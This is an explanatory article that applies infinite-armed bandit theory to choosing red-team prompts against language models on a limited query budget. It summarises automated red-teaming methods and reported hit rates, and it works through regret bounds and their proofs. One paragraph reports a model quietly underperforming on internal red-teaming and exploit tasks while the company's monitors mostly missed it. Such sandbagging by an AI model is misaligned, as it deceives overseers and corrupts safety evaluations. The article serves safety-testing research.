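# Searching for rare AI failures on a fixed budget: what the infinite-armed bandit bound says about red-team sampling

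## Red-teaming as drawing from an unlimited supply of prompts

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. In a 2024 paper on its work with outside testers, quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". An attack on a language model is usually a text prompt that gets the model to insult its user, leak private data or explain how to make a poison.

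People first wrote such prompts by hand, and some still do. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published 38,961 attacks from human testers. Writing prompts by hand is slow and expensive, which limits their number and variety. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model to write the prompts, and most automated red-teaming since then has followed their loop. A generator writes a prompt, the target (the model under test) answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The query is a hit if it does and a miss otherwise.

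In that first experiment, the generator was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was the same model set up as a chatbot. The judge was a smaller model the team had trained to recognise offensive replies. (A judge can be far simpler, such as Perez and colleagues' example of a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number.) The generator wrote half a million questions of the kind one might ask a stranger, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, 18,444 hits in all. The judge probably flagged some harmless replies and missed some offensive ones, since classifiers of harmful text make both kinds of error.

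The large laboratories now train models specifically to act as the generator. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that searches for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider deployment. The model sends a prompt, reads the response, then adjusts the prompt and tries again, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

### Prompts are plentiful and queries are not

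A generator of this kind never runs out of prompts. Perez and colleagues sampled from theirs with fresh random seeds, and the only limits they saw on the number of distinct prompts were computing power and the variety of what the model wrote. Even a generator that only recombines existing text can produce far more prompts than a test run can try. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines about 50,000 harmful queries with pairs of tactics from a list of 13,000, which allows over 8 trillion different instructions. Each test run lasted 10,000 trials, so it covered about one instruction in 800 million.

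Queries are scarce because each one uses tokens, computing time and money. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives this as the reason testers often cannot run even a fixed library of known attacks in full against every model and every defence. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a testing framework for AI agents, treats exchanges with the target as a resource whose use should be reported alongside the findings. Its testing programs stop looking for a type of flaw once they have confirmed one instance.

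Testers also compare methods by how many queries each one needs. Anthropic's automated system Anvil sent 435 requests before it found its first substantive leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). This 235-fold difference leaves little doubt that the choice of the next prompt matters. Statisticians began studying how much any method of choosing could save, and how much every method must waste, long before language models existed.

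### From two arms to more arms than pulls

This kind of question is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the general setting, in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a random reward from the chosen arm only. Each pick must balance exploration, which means trying an uncertain arm to learn about it, against exploitation, which means using the arm that has given the best rewards so far.

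Suppose a tester has two prompts and 1,000 queries. Prompt A produces a hit on 30% of tries and prompt B on 10%, but the tester knows neither figure. Using only A would produce 300 hits on average, and alternating between the two would produce 200. To learn that A is better, the tester has to try B, and each query used on B instead of A loses a fifth of a hit on average. Trying each prompt only a few times is risky, because after five tries of each, B has at least as many hits as A about one time in three.

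The statistician Herbert Robbins studied the two-armed case in 1952. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (1997), by Berry, Chen and colleagues, describes one rule from that work, which is to repeat an arm after a success and switch after a failure. In the example, this yields about 212 hits, slightly more than blind alternation and well short of 300. The rule uses only the last result, so it keeps going back to B. Robbins also found rules that use the whole record, and over a long enough run their share of successes reaches that of the better arm.

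With two arms, or with the library of 30 known attacks in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*, a tester can hope to learn something about every arm. This is no longer possible when there are more arms than pulls. Berry and colleagues studied the extreme case, an unlimited supply of arms, where most arms will stay untried whatever rule the tester follows. Before each pull, the tester chooses between returning to an old arm and drawing a new one, knowing only what kind of arms the supply tends to contain. A red team might return to an old arm to check that a hit was not a fluke, for example, or to collect more failing responses for training.

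After one pull, the choice is simple, because an arm is worth pulling again only if it succeeded. But if an arm succeeds ten times and then fails once, whether to keep it depends on the length of that run and on how many pulls remain, and Berry and colleagues write that the answer is not easy to find in general. Red-teaming looks much like two of the uses they had in mind: drilling for oil, where a company can always move to another site, and testing drugs when the supply of molecules is abundant.

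| Bandit term | Meaning in red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Arm | One fixed prompt, or one fixed attack instruction |
| Pull | One query with that prompt |
| Success | A hit: the judge scores the response as a failure of the target |
| Failure | A miss: any other response |
| Success probability of an arm | The prompt's hit rate, *p* |
| Distribution of success probabilities, *F* | The rate distribution: how hit rates vary over the prompts that a generator produces |
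| Horizon, *n* | The budget: the total number of queries |
| Strategy | The rule that picks the next prompt from the results so far |

The words "success" and "failure" are easy to confuse here, because a success in the bandit problem corresponds to a failure by the target model. Berry and colleagues try to minimise the long-run failure rate, which in red-teaming means minimising the share of queries on which the target behaves well. Calling a query a "hit" if the target misbehaves and a "miss" if it behaves well avoids this confusion.

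The arm in the first row of the table can be either a fixed prompt or an instruction to an attacker model. If it is a fixed prompt, the only randomness in a pull comes from the target's answer (and perhaps from the judge). If it is an instruction, as in the system with 8 trillion instructions, the attacker writes a new prompt on each pull, and the hit rate averages over all the prompts it might write.

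### Regret, in numbers

The usual measure of a rule is regret, which Chen and colleagues define as the gap between what the learner obtained and what an oracle would have obtained, typically by using the best arm from the start. With an unlimited supply there may be no best arm, since a slightly better one could always turn up. The tester then compares the rule against the top rate, p*, which is the highest hit rate that the rate distribution allows. Cumulative regret is the budget times p*, minus the expected number of hits.

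If 95% of a generator's prompts never work and the other 5% work on 40% of tries, the top rate is 0.4. With a budget of 100 queries, a tester who used a good prompt from the start would expect 40 hits. A tester who uses a new prompt for every query hits with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 each time and expects 2 hits, for a cumulative regret of 38.

A better rule is to draw a new prompt for each query until one hits, then repeat that prompt until the budget is gone. In this example a single hit shows that the prompt is good, because bad prompts never hit. A single miss lowers the chance that the prompt is good from 5% to about 3%, so a new prompt is more likely to hit on the next query. This rule raises the expected number of hits to about 23.5 and lowers the regret to about 16.5. Nearly all of the remaining regret comes from searching for a good prompt. The first hit would take 50 queries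 on average without a budget limit, and about 13% of the time the budget runs out before any prompt hits.

Real hit rates are distributed less neatly, and a single hit rarely shows whether a prompt is among the best. Some regret is also unavoidable. Berry and colleagues proved that when hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no rule can reduce the expected number of misses below about the square root of twice the budget.

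The rate distribution depends on the generator, the target and the judge. A weak generator can make a fragile target look safe. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model underperformed on red-teaming work and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it. If such a model were the generator, low hit rates would reflect its lack of effort as well as the target's strength.

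### Two meanings of "rare"

Red-team prompts now rarely succeed against the best-defended models. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) ran 1,849 prompts that asked for help with computer misuse. The leading open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, gave a violating response to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the two strongest for less than 1%.

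A figure like "under 1%" could mean that only a few prompts work, but work often, or that even the best prompt seldom works. The 3.7% reported by Perez and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. They had a single reply to each question, so we cannot tell whether 3.7% of the questions always drew an offensive reply or every question drew one 3.7% of the time.

Two generators can have the same average hit rate but pose very different problems for a bandit. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 from the first generator always hits and the rest never do, while every prompt from the second hits with probability 0.001. A tester who sends 1,000 different prompts from either generator expects one hit and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. With the first generator, the top hit rate is 1, and a tester who finds a hit can repeat that prompt and hit on every remaining query. With the second, every prompt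 already has the top rate of 0.001, so repeating a prompt that hit is no better than trying a new one, and every search rule has zero regret. Low regret can therefore mean either that the tester searched well or that no prompt was better than the others.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use separate measures for the two meanings. They call the hit rate the "elicitation probability" of a query, meaning the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. From it they compute the share of queries whose hit rate is above some threshold and, separately, the highest hit rate among a given number of queries. When they sampled repeatedly from the same query, they found many queries with hit rates below 0.01 but above zero, including attack prompts that the target refused most of the time. Real prompts can therefore be rare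 in the second sense, that of a low hit rate on a given query. This matters because test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a failure that no tester saw can still reach users.

### What the bandit model takes for granted

Berry and colleagues warned that their assumptions may not fit a given application, in which case the results "do not apply, at least not perfectly". Three of these assumptions matter most for red-teaming.

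One assumption is that repeated queries of the same prompt are independent, each hitting with the same probability *p*. The paper's counterexample is a worker who gets better at a job by doing it, so early results don't accurately predict later ones.

The model also assumes that the hit rates of different prompts are independent draws from the rate distribution, so the result of one prompt carries no information about the next. Berry and colleagues doubted this for drug testing, where the available molecules may well be related, and there is reason to doubt it for generated prompts too. When Perez and colleagues trained their generator by rewarding it for hits, its most successful version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it kept repeating one idea, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming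 for Large Language Models*, found the same repetition in their own experiments and attributed it to training that rewards hits but not novelty. A thousand misses from such a generator may show little more than that one idea failed.

The last assumption is that the tester knows the rate distribution before the first query. Berry and colleagues deliberately set aside the "interesting and difficult" case in which the distribution is unknown and each arm's results help to reveal it. Red teams nearly always face this case. They may have success rates from earlier tests, but *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* found that these become less reliable once the target has a new defence.

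## How the square-root bound is derived

Berry and colleagues first take the known rate distribution *F* to be uniform on (0, 1), so a new arm is as likely to have a hit rate between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. This keeps the algebra short, but it means the average new arm hits half the time, which is much higher than is typical in red-teaming. The top rate is 1 because the supply contains arms with hit rates arbitrarily close to 1, so cumulative regret is the expected number of misses.

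A new arm hits with probability 1/2. The probability that it hits on the next pull rises to 2/3 after one hit and falls to 1/3 after one miss. If its first *s* pulls all hit, the probability is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2), so an arm that hits on each of its first 100 pulls has an expected miss rate of 1/102.

### Dropping an arm at its first miss

The simplest rule in the paper is to stay with an arm until it misses, then take a new one and never go back. Berry and colleagues call this the 1-failure strategy. It extends Robbins's rule for two arms to an unlimited supply of arms.

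To count its misses, we need to know how long an arm lasts. An arm with hit rate *p* starts with at least *s* hits in a row with probability *p*^*s*. Averaged over the uniform distribution, this is

∫₀¹ *p*^*s* d*p* = 1/(*s* + 1).

Half of all new arms hit at least once before missing, a third hit at least twice, and one in 101 hits at least 100 times. These probabilities add up to the expected number of hits before the first miss, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is about ln *n* when the sum stops at the budget of *n* pulls. Each arm therefore lasts about ln *n* pulls on average and ends with one miss. Over the whole budget, the tester misses about *n*/ln *n* times, or on about 1/ln *n* of all pulls.

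For *n* = 10,000 the formula gives about 1,086 misses. Chan and Hu (2018), in *Infinite Arms Bandit*, simulated the rule 10,000 times at this budget and found an average of 1,123 misses, or 11% of pulls. The share shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, but so slowly that halving it would take a budget of about 100 million.

This rule throws away excellent arms. An arm with a hit rate of 99% lasts 100 pulls on average, and then a single miss ends its use. The obvious repair is to allow *k* misses before dropping an arm, but this doesn't help. An arm with hit rate *p* takes *k*/(1 − *p*) pulls on average to miss *k* times, so the tester stays *k* times as long and pays *k* times as many misses. The ratio of misses to pulls is unchanged, except that the budget cuts short more of the long stays on the best arms, which makes larger values of *k* slightly worse. Berry and colleagues put the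 miss share at about

1 / (1 + 1/(*k* + 1) + 1/(*k* + 2) + … + 1/*n*).

With 10,000 pulls, that is 10.2% for *k* = 1 and 12.7% for *k* = 10. For any fixed *k*, it approaches 1/ln *n* as the budget grows.

Another repair is to drop an arm once its observed miss rate rises above a fixed limit, say 5%. If the budget is large enough, this is worse than dropping the arm at its first miss. With any budget, the tester can settle on an arm whose true miss rate is 4%, which may never exceed the limit. The expected share of misses therefore stays above some positive level however large the budget is, so a good rule has to become stricter as the budget grows.

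### Waiting for a long run of hits

Berry and colleagues found such a rule by setting the required number of consecutive hits to the square root of the budget. The tester drops each arm at its first miss until one arm hits √*n* times in a row, then uses that arm for all remaining pulls, even if it later misses. They call this the non-recalling √*n*-run strategy, because the tester never returns to an arm after leaving it. With 10,000 pulls, the tester waits for 100 hits in a row.

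The expected number of misses is at most about 2√*n*. The first √*n* comes from the search. A new arm produces a run of √*n* hits with probability 1/(√*n* + 1), so the tester tries an average of √*n* unsuccessful arms before finding one that does, and each adds one miss. The second √*n* comes from the arm the tester keeps. Its expected miss rate is about 1/√*n*, which adds up to at most about √*n* misses over *n* pulls.

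For *n* = 10,000 this gives 100 misses in the search and at most 100 afterwards. The true total is a little under 200 because the search uses some of the budget. Each arm takes about 5.2 pulls during the search, so finding a run takes about 520 pulls. The remaining 9,480 pulls have a miss rate of 1/102 and produce about 93 misses. The total is 193, which matches the average in Chan and Hu's simulation.

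Choosing √*n* balances the misses during the search against the misses afterwards. If the tester waited for only 50 hits in a row, the search would produce 50 misses, but the chosen arm would then miss about 200 times. Waiting for 200 hits in a row would produce 200 misses during the search and about 50 afterwards.

The tester therefore discards many arms after a single miss. Berry and colleagues noted that this would be a strange way to run a firm, since employers dislike firing people after one mistake, though they suggested air traffic control as a possible exception. Red teams can discard prompts after one miss without this concern.

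The 1997 paper contains two more rules of this type, both of which let the tester return to an earlier arm. In the √*n*-run strategy with recall, the tester tries at most √*n* arms and, if none produces the required run, returns to the one with the best record. In the learning strategy, the tester drops each arm at its first miss for the first √*n* ln *n* pulls (921 when *n* is 10,000), then switches to the arm with the best record. Berry and colleagues gave 2√*n* as the upper limit for both.

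The simulations contradict this. At *n* = 10,000, where 2√*n* is 200, Chan and Hu found 260 misses for the run strategy with recall and 311 for the learning strategy. At *n* = 100,000, where 2√*n* is 632, they found 844 and 1,060. The difference probably arises because both proofs treat the arm with the best record as if it had the highest hit rate. The best of √*n* arms has an expected miss rate of 1/(√*n* + 1), but the tester cannot see which arm that is. With 100 arms, there is a 37% chance that none of them gives a run of 100 hits. The tester then returns to the arm with the longest run, but that arm has already missed once, so its expected miss rate is about twice that of an arm with an unbroken run of the same length. Including this effect raises the expected misses for the run strategy with recall to about 2.7√*n* for large budgets, in line with the simulations.

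The proof for the rule without recall does not have this problem. All these rules are still far better than dropping every arm at its first miss.

### The 1997 lower bound and the gap in its proof

Berry and colleagues also wanted to know how much better any rule could possibly do. Their proof starts from the number of arms the tester uses, *c*. The tester pulls each of them at least once, and a single pull of a random arm costs half a miss on average, so this part costs *c*/2 misses. Now suppose that somebody tells the tester which of the *c* arms is best, and the tester uses it for the other *n* − *c* pulls. The best of *c* uniform draws has an expected miss rate of 1/(*c* + 1). The expected number of misses is then at least

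*c*/2 + (*n* − *c*)/(*c* + 1).

Adding arms raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when *c* is about √(2*n*), where it equals √(2(*n* + 1)) − 3/2, or roughly √(2*n*). For *n* = 10,000, this gives 141 arms and 140 misses. The number of arms usually varies between test runs, but the formula is convex in *c*, so by Jensen's inequality this variation can only raise the average.

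In *Two-Target Algorithms for Infinite-Armed Bandits with Bernoulli Rewards*, Bonald and Proutière (2013) pointed out a mistake in the proof. The formula treats the *c* arms as ordinary uniform draws, whatever *c* turns out to be. But the tester decides whether to draw another arm based on how the earlier ones performed, so a small *c* usually means that one of the arms was very good.

In an extreme example, a tester with 100 pulls follows the 1-failure strategy and uses only one arm. For *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, the formula gives at least 50 misses. But the tester stays with the first arm throughout only if the first 99 pulls all hit, so there can be at most one miss.

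In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Two-Target Algorithms*, one referee could not find the faulty assumption in the 1997 paper by Berry and colleagues and was not convinced that the proof was wrong. Bonald and Proutière replied that the proof relied on the assumption without stating it. The single-arm example shows that Bonald and Proutière were right.

### One miss for every abandoned arm

The √(2*n*) figure is still correct, but Bonald and Proutière proved it differently. They imagine an oracle that reveals an arm's exact hit rate as soon as the arm has missed once. A tester can ignore this information, so the oracle cannot make the best achievable result worse. Any limit on a tester with the oracle therefore also applies to a tester without it.

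With the oracle, the problem becomes simple. The tester draws arms, pays one miss to learn each arm's hit rate, and stops on finding one that is good enough. Suppose "good enough" means a miss rate below some threshold *t*. A fraction *t* of all arms meet this standard, so the tester needs 1/*t* arms on average and pays 1/*t* misses. The miss rate of the accepted arm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *t*, so it averages *t*/2 and costs about *nt*/2 misses over the budget. The total is

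1/*t* + *nt*/2.

With 10,000 pulls, a loose threshold of 5% leads to 20 misses in the search and 250 afterwards, while a strict threshold of 0.5% leads to 200 and then 25. Setting the derivative of total misses, −1/*t*² + *n*/2, to zero gives the best threshold, *t* = √(2/*n*), or 1.41% in this example. The tester then goes through about 71 arms, with about 71 misses in the search and another 71 while using the accepted arm. In general, each part is √(*n*/2), so the total is √(2*n*), or 141 misses here.

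A more complicated plan than a fixed threshold would not help. Suppose the best arm so far has miss rate *x*. Trying one more arm adds one miss. The new arm is better with probability *x*, and if it is better, its miss rate is lower by *x*/2 on average. Over *n* pulls, the expected reduction is therefore *nx*²/2 misses. This is more than one miss only when *x* is above √(2/*n*), so the tester should keep trying new arms above that threshold and stop below it. Chan and Hu use this comparison in their proof.

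The search uses up part of the budget, about 300 of the 10,000 pulls in the example, so the accepted arm gets fewer than *n* pulls. Chan and Hu give the tester the lost pulls back at the end. The minimum for this modified problem is exactly √(2*n*), and they show that the misses on the extra pulls become negligible compared with √*n* as the budget grows. At *n* = 10,000 the correction is about three misses, so the real minimum could be nearer 138 than 141.

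Bonald and Proutière's proof covers only rules that always repeat an arm after it hits. When a NeurIPS referee asked them to remove this restriction, they replied that it was "probably not critical" but that they had not managed to remove it. Chan and Hu state their bound for every rule. They assume that a tester with the oracle's help does best by playing each arm until its first miss. This is plausible because an arm that has only hit is a better prospect than an untried one.

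Berry and colleagues' proof is faulty but reaches the right number because, in effect, it contains two errors that cancel out. They counted half a miss for each arm, although a tester who abandons an arm sensibly has seen it miss once. They also assumed about twice the correct miss rate for the final arm, because a tester who can stop as soon as a good arm turns up finds a better one for the same average number of arms. If the tester uses *a* arms on average, their total is about *a*/2 + *n*/*a* and the correct total is about *a* + *n*/(2*a*). Both have a minimum of √(2*n*), but for *n* = 10,000 the first reaches it at 141 arms and the second at 71. Later papers, including *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020), still credit the bound to the 1997 paper.

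### Reaching the bound with two targets

In 1997, the lower bound was √(2*n*) misses, and the best known rule had 2√*n*. At *n* = 10,000, these are 141 and 200 misses. Berry and colleagues suspected, but had not proved, that 2√*n* was the best possible. Bonald and Proutière disproved this by finding a rule that gets arbitrarily close to √(2*n*) when the budget is large.

The run strategy is weak because a single run of hits gives only a rough idea of how good an arm is. At *n* = 10,000, an arm with a 1% miss rate is well worth keeping, but it fails the test of 100 hits in a row 63% of the time. An arm with a 3% miss rate is not worth keeping, yet it passes about 5% of the time.

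Bonald and Proutière's rule has two tests. The first removes bad arms quickly, and the second measures the survivors more carefully. The tester first picks a whole number *m* of at least 2, which sets how many misses an arm may have before the final decision. An arm must then meet two targets:

1. At its first miss, it must have at least ∛(*n*/2) hits.
2. At its *m*-th miss, it must have at least *m*√(*n*/2) hits in total.

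The tester drops an arm that fails either test and uses the first arm that passes both until the budget is gone. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 3, an arm needs 17 hits before its first miss and 212 hits before its third. Only one new arm in 18 passes the first test, so the tester drops nearly all the bad arms after one miss. The second test requires about 71 hits for every miss, or a miss rate of about 1.41%, which is the same threshold a tester with an oracle would use. The tester uses the arm's record to estimate what the oracle would have revealed, and the estimate improves as *m* increases.

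For large budgets, Bonald and Proutière proved that the expected number of misses is at most

(√2 + 1/(*m*√2)) × √*n*.

At *n* = 10,000, this formula gives 165 misses for *m* = 3 and 153 for *m* = 6. A larger *m* brings the result closer to √(2*n*) in the long run, but it also adds misses on each arm that reaches the second test. At this budget, Chan and Hu found 167 misses for *m* = 3, 165 for *m* = 6 and 173 for *m* = 9, so an intermediate *m* works best. Bonald and Proutière also gave a guarantee for finite budgets, but it is loose. For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 3, it allows about 257 misses, far more than in the simulations.

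Chan and Hu later found a rule that did slightly better. The tester checks an arm's record against the threshold after every miss and drops the arm once its miss rate is clearly too high, whereas under the two-target rule the tester decides only at the arm's first and *m*-th misses.

| Rule | Misses for large *n* | Formula at *n* = 10,000 | Simulated at *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at first miss | *n*/ln *n* | 1,086 | 1,123 |
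| Learning strategy | 2√*n* in the 1997 paper | 200 | 311 |
| √*n*-run with recall | 2√*n* in the 1997 paper | 200 | 260 |
| √*n*-run without recall | 2√*n* | 200 | 193 |
| Two-target, *m* = 6 | 1.53√*n* | 153 | 165 |
| Chan and Hu's rule | √(2*n*) | 141 | 162 |
| Lower bound | √(2*n*) | 141 | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the first step, committing to an arm that has given a long run of hits. This cuts the misses from 1,123 to 193. All the later work on the uniform case saved about 30 more.

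Each of these rules except the first requires the tester to know the budget in advance. Bonald and Proutière also gave a version for a tester who does not know when testing will end. Its targets rise as the test goes on, so the tester may have to give up an arm that was good enough earlier. The expected number of misses can come arbitrarily close to 2√*n*. They conjectured that no rule can do better without knowing the budget. If they are right, not knowing the budget leads to about 41% more misses in the uniform case.

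### Rate distributions other than the uniform

Berry and colleagues extended their lower bound to other rate distributions, including uniform ones that end below a hit rate of 1. Their Theorem 11 covers any continuous *F* on the interval from 0 to 1. It uses the same imaginary procedure as before: pull each of *c* arms once, learn which is best, and use that arm for the rest of the budget. The expected number of misses is

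*G*(*c*) = *c* ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p* + (*n* − *c*) ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*)^*c* d*p*.

Here *F*(*p*) is the probability that a new arm has a hit rate of at most *p*. The first integral is the average miss rate of a new arm, and the second is the expected miss rate of the best of *c* arms. The theorem's lower bound on the miss share is the smallest value of *G*(*c*) divided by *n*.

The proof contains the same mistake as the proof for the uniform case, but here the two errors no longer cancel. Bonald and Proutière gave a counterexample with *F*(*p*) = √*p*, where low hit rates are more common than high ones. Theorem 11 gives a lower bound of about 4√(*n*/3) misses, or 231 at *n* = 10,000. The two-target rule gets arbitrarily close to 2√*n* misses for large budgets, which would be 200 at the same *n*. A valid lower bound cannot be higher than what a rule achieves, so the theorem is false. Before Bonald and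 Proutière published the counterexample, 洪 (2011) had repeated the bound as valid in *吃角子老虎問題之最佳貝氏策略*.

The threshold argument still works, and it gives a correct bound for general *F*. As before, the tester should keep searching as long as one more arm saves more than one miss on average. The best threshold *t* therefore solves

*n* × E[max(*t* − miss rate of a new arm, 0)] = 1,

and the lower bound for large budgets is *nt* misses. For the uniform distribution the expectation is *t*²/2, which brings back *t* = √(2/*n*) and a bound of √(2*n*). Chan and Hu proved this version for distributions in which the chance of drawing an arm with a miss rate below *t* shrinks like a power of *t*.

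That power, the tail exponent, measures how scarce the very good arms are. In the uniform case it is 1, because halving *t* halves the chance of finding an arm that meets the standard. If halving *t* cuts the chance to a quarter, the tail exponent is 2. The lower bound grows as the budget *n* raised to the power (tail exponent)/(tail exponent + 1), which is *n*^(1/2) in the uniform case and *n*^(2/3) when the tail exponent is 2.

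If the chance that an arm's miss rate is below *t* is exactly *t*², then at *n* = 10,000 the best threshold is about 6.7% and the bound is about 669 misses, nearly five times the 141 of the uniform case. The best arms still hit almost every time, but the tester has to try many more arms to find one.

The choice of rule also matters more when good arms are scarce. Lin and Shiau (2000), in *Some optimal strategies for bandit problems with beta prior distributions*, showed that rules that drop an arm after a fixed number of misses perform badly then. In the example with *t*², an arm takes two pulls on average to produce its first miss, so a tester who drops arms at the first miss will miss on half of all pulls, however large the budget is. Chan and Hu simulated another distribution with a tail exponent of 2, in which hit rates near 0 and near 1 are both uncommon. At *n* = 10,000, the lower bound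 was 495 misses, while the two-target rule with *m* = 6 had 600 and the run strategy without recall had 903.

These comparisons concern how fast the share of misses falls. A much weaker property is that the share eventually falls to zero. 洪 proved that all three rules of the run and learning type have this property for any *F* that reaches up to a hit rate of 1, but a rule can have it and still do badly on a realistic budget. For example, Herschkorn, Peköz and Ross proposed a rule in 1995 in which the tester keeps the first arm until it misses once, the second until it misses twice in a row, and so on. Its share of hits approaches the top rate for every *F*. But with a uniform *F* and 500 pulls, Berry and colleagues report that it hits only 79% of the time, while their own rules reach up to 92%.

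### What the bound applies to

The lower bound applies to a rule's average number of misses over many runs, with new arms drawn from *F* and random answers each time. A single run can do much better. In the uniform case, one tester in 100 starts with an arm whose miss rate is below 1%, and using it for all 10,000 pulls would give about 50 misses on average. But always keeping the first arm, whatever its miss rate, would give an average of 5,000 misses across all testers.

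It also depends on *F*, which Berry and colleagues assume the tester knows. That assumption matters less for the lower bound than for the rules that approach it. If hit rates are uniform, a tester who doesn't know this still cannot beat √(2*n*) on average. But to get close to that figure with the two-target rule, the tester has to set the right targets, which depend on how common the best arms are.

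The bound compares the tester with the top of *F*, which in the uniform case is an arm that never misses. No tester will ever draw such an arm. About half of the 141 misses at *n* = 10,000 come from using an arm that is excellent but not perfect, and the tester could reduce that half only by searching longer, which would add misses during the search. The tester still hits on 98.6% of pulls, because a uniform *F* includes plenty of arms that nearly always work. The distribution for Perez and colleagues' generator was clearly very different, since its questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time.

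## What changes when even the best prompt rarely works

When hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, some prompts hit almost every time, so a miss is useful evidence and lowers a new prompt's expected hit rate from 1/2 to 1/3. If the range is only 0 to 0.1, a miss lowers the expected hit rate only from 5% to 4.9%, because even the best prompts miss nine times out of ten. *Anytime many-armed bandits* (Teytaud, Gelly and Sebag, 2007) calls a bandit problem easy if its good arms have a success probability close to 1, and difficult otherwise. Red-teaming a well-defended target is probably difficult in this sense.

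Regret also no longer equals the number of misses. With a top rate of 0.1 and 10,000 queries, a tester who used a top prompt every time would have no regret but would still miss about 9,000 times.

### How regret grows with the budget

Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, worked out how fast regret grows for any top rate p*. Their one assumption about the rate distribution is that it has a tail exponent, now measured from p* instead of from a hit rate of 1:

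P(*p* > p* − ε) ≈ constant × ε^(tail exponent).

More precisely, for small ε the chance must lie between two constant multiples of that power. When hit rates are uniform between 0 and 0.1, the tail exponent is still 1.

Wang and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times the following:

| Top rate | Tail exponent | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | *n*^(tail exponent/(tail exponent + 1)) × ln *n* |
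| Below 1 | Above 1 | *n*^(tail exponent/(tail exponent + 1)) × ln *n* |
| Below 1 | Exactly 1 | √*n* × (ln *n*)² |
| Below 1 | Below 1 | √*n* × ln *n* |

They also proved that no rule can do better than a constant times *n*^(tail exponent/(tail exponent + 1)), whatever the top rate. Apart from the logarithms, this lower bound matches their algorithm's guarantee in the first three rows, but they left a gap between the two in the last row. With a tail exponent of 1/2, for example, the algorithm guarantees about √*n*, but the lower bound is only the cube root of *n*.

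The top hit rate matters because it affects how noisy the results are for prompts near the top. To reject a prompt whose hit rate is Δ below the top, the tester needs roughly *V*/Δ² + 1/Δ pulls, ignoring logarithms, where *V* is the variance of a single result. Each pull loses Δ hits on average, so rejecting the prompt loses about *V*/Δ + 1 hits. If the top rate is 1, prompts near the top almost always hit, so their variance shrinks along with Δ and every rejection loses about the same number of hits. If the top rate is lower, the variance doesn't shrink, and rejecting prompts just below the top loses many more hits. This raises the total loss only if such prompts are common, which is why the rate at which the total grows changes at a tail exponent of 1.

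For a tail exponent of 1 or more, the power of *n* is the same whether the top rate is 1 or 0.1. The damage from a low top rate is in the constants, which these formulas leave out. The algorithm itself shows how large they can be. It works as follows:

1. Before testing, choose a number of prompts, *K*. It should be of the order of *n*^(tail exponent/2) if the top rate and the tail exponent are both below 1, and *n*^(tail exponent/(tail exponent + 1)) otherwise.
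2. Draw *K* prompts from the generator and use no others.
3. Before each query, give every prompt a score equal to its observed hit rate plus √(2*VE*/*s*) + 3*E*/*s*. Here *s* is the number of times the tester has used the prompt, *V* is the observed variance of its results, and *E* is a number that grows very slowly during the test.
4. Query the prompt with the highest score. Untried prompts have an infinite score, so each prompt gets at least one query.

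The added terms favour prompts with few queries, whose true hit rate could still be high. Wang and colleagues also gave a version that adds a new prompt from time to time, for testers who don't know the budget.

With 10,000 queries and hit rates uniform between 0 and 0.1, *K* is about 100, so each prompt gets 100 queries on average. Near the end of the test, *E* is about 9, so the last term of the score is about 0.27 for a prompt with 100 queries. That is nearly three times the whole range of hit rates, so the scores hardly separate good prompts from bad ones. By a rough calculation, the best prompts get about twice as many queries as the worst, and the overall hit rate is 5.6%, compared with 5% from using a new prompt for every query. The √*n* guarantee holds, but it is nearly uninformative at this budget.

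To choose *K*, the tester also needs to know the tail exponent and whether the top rate is below 1. Pilliat (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, cites a proof that no rule can adapt its cumulative regret to an unknown rate distribution, even within very simple classes.

### Checking three theorems from 1997

Berry and colleagues had already considered hit rates spread uniformly over an interval [*a*, *b*] with *b* below 1. Their introduction warns that some misses are then unavoidable and that the best strategies are "qualitatively different". But their Theorems 8 to 10 use the same three rules as before, replacing √*n* with √(*n*(*b* − *a*)). According to the theorems, the share of misses is at most

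(1 − *b*) + 2√((*b* − *a*)/*n*),

at least for large budgets. The only proof is a remark that the earlier arguments apply "with little modification".

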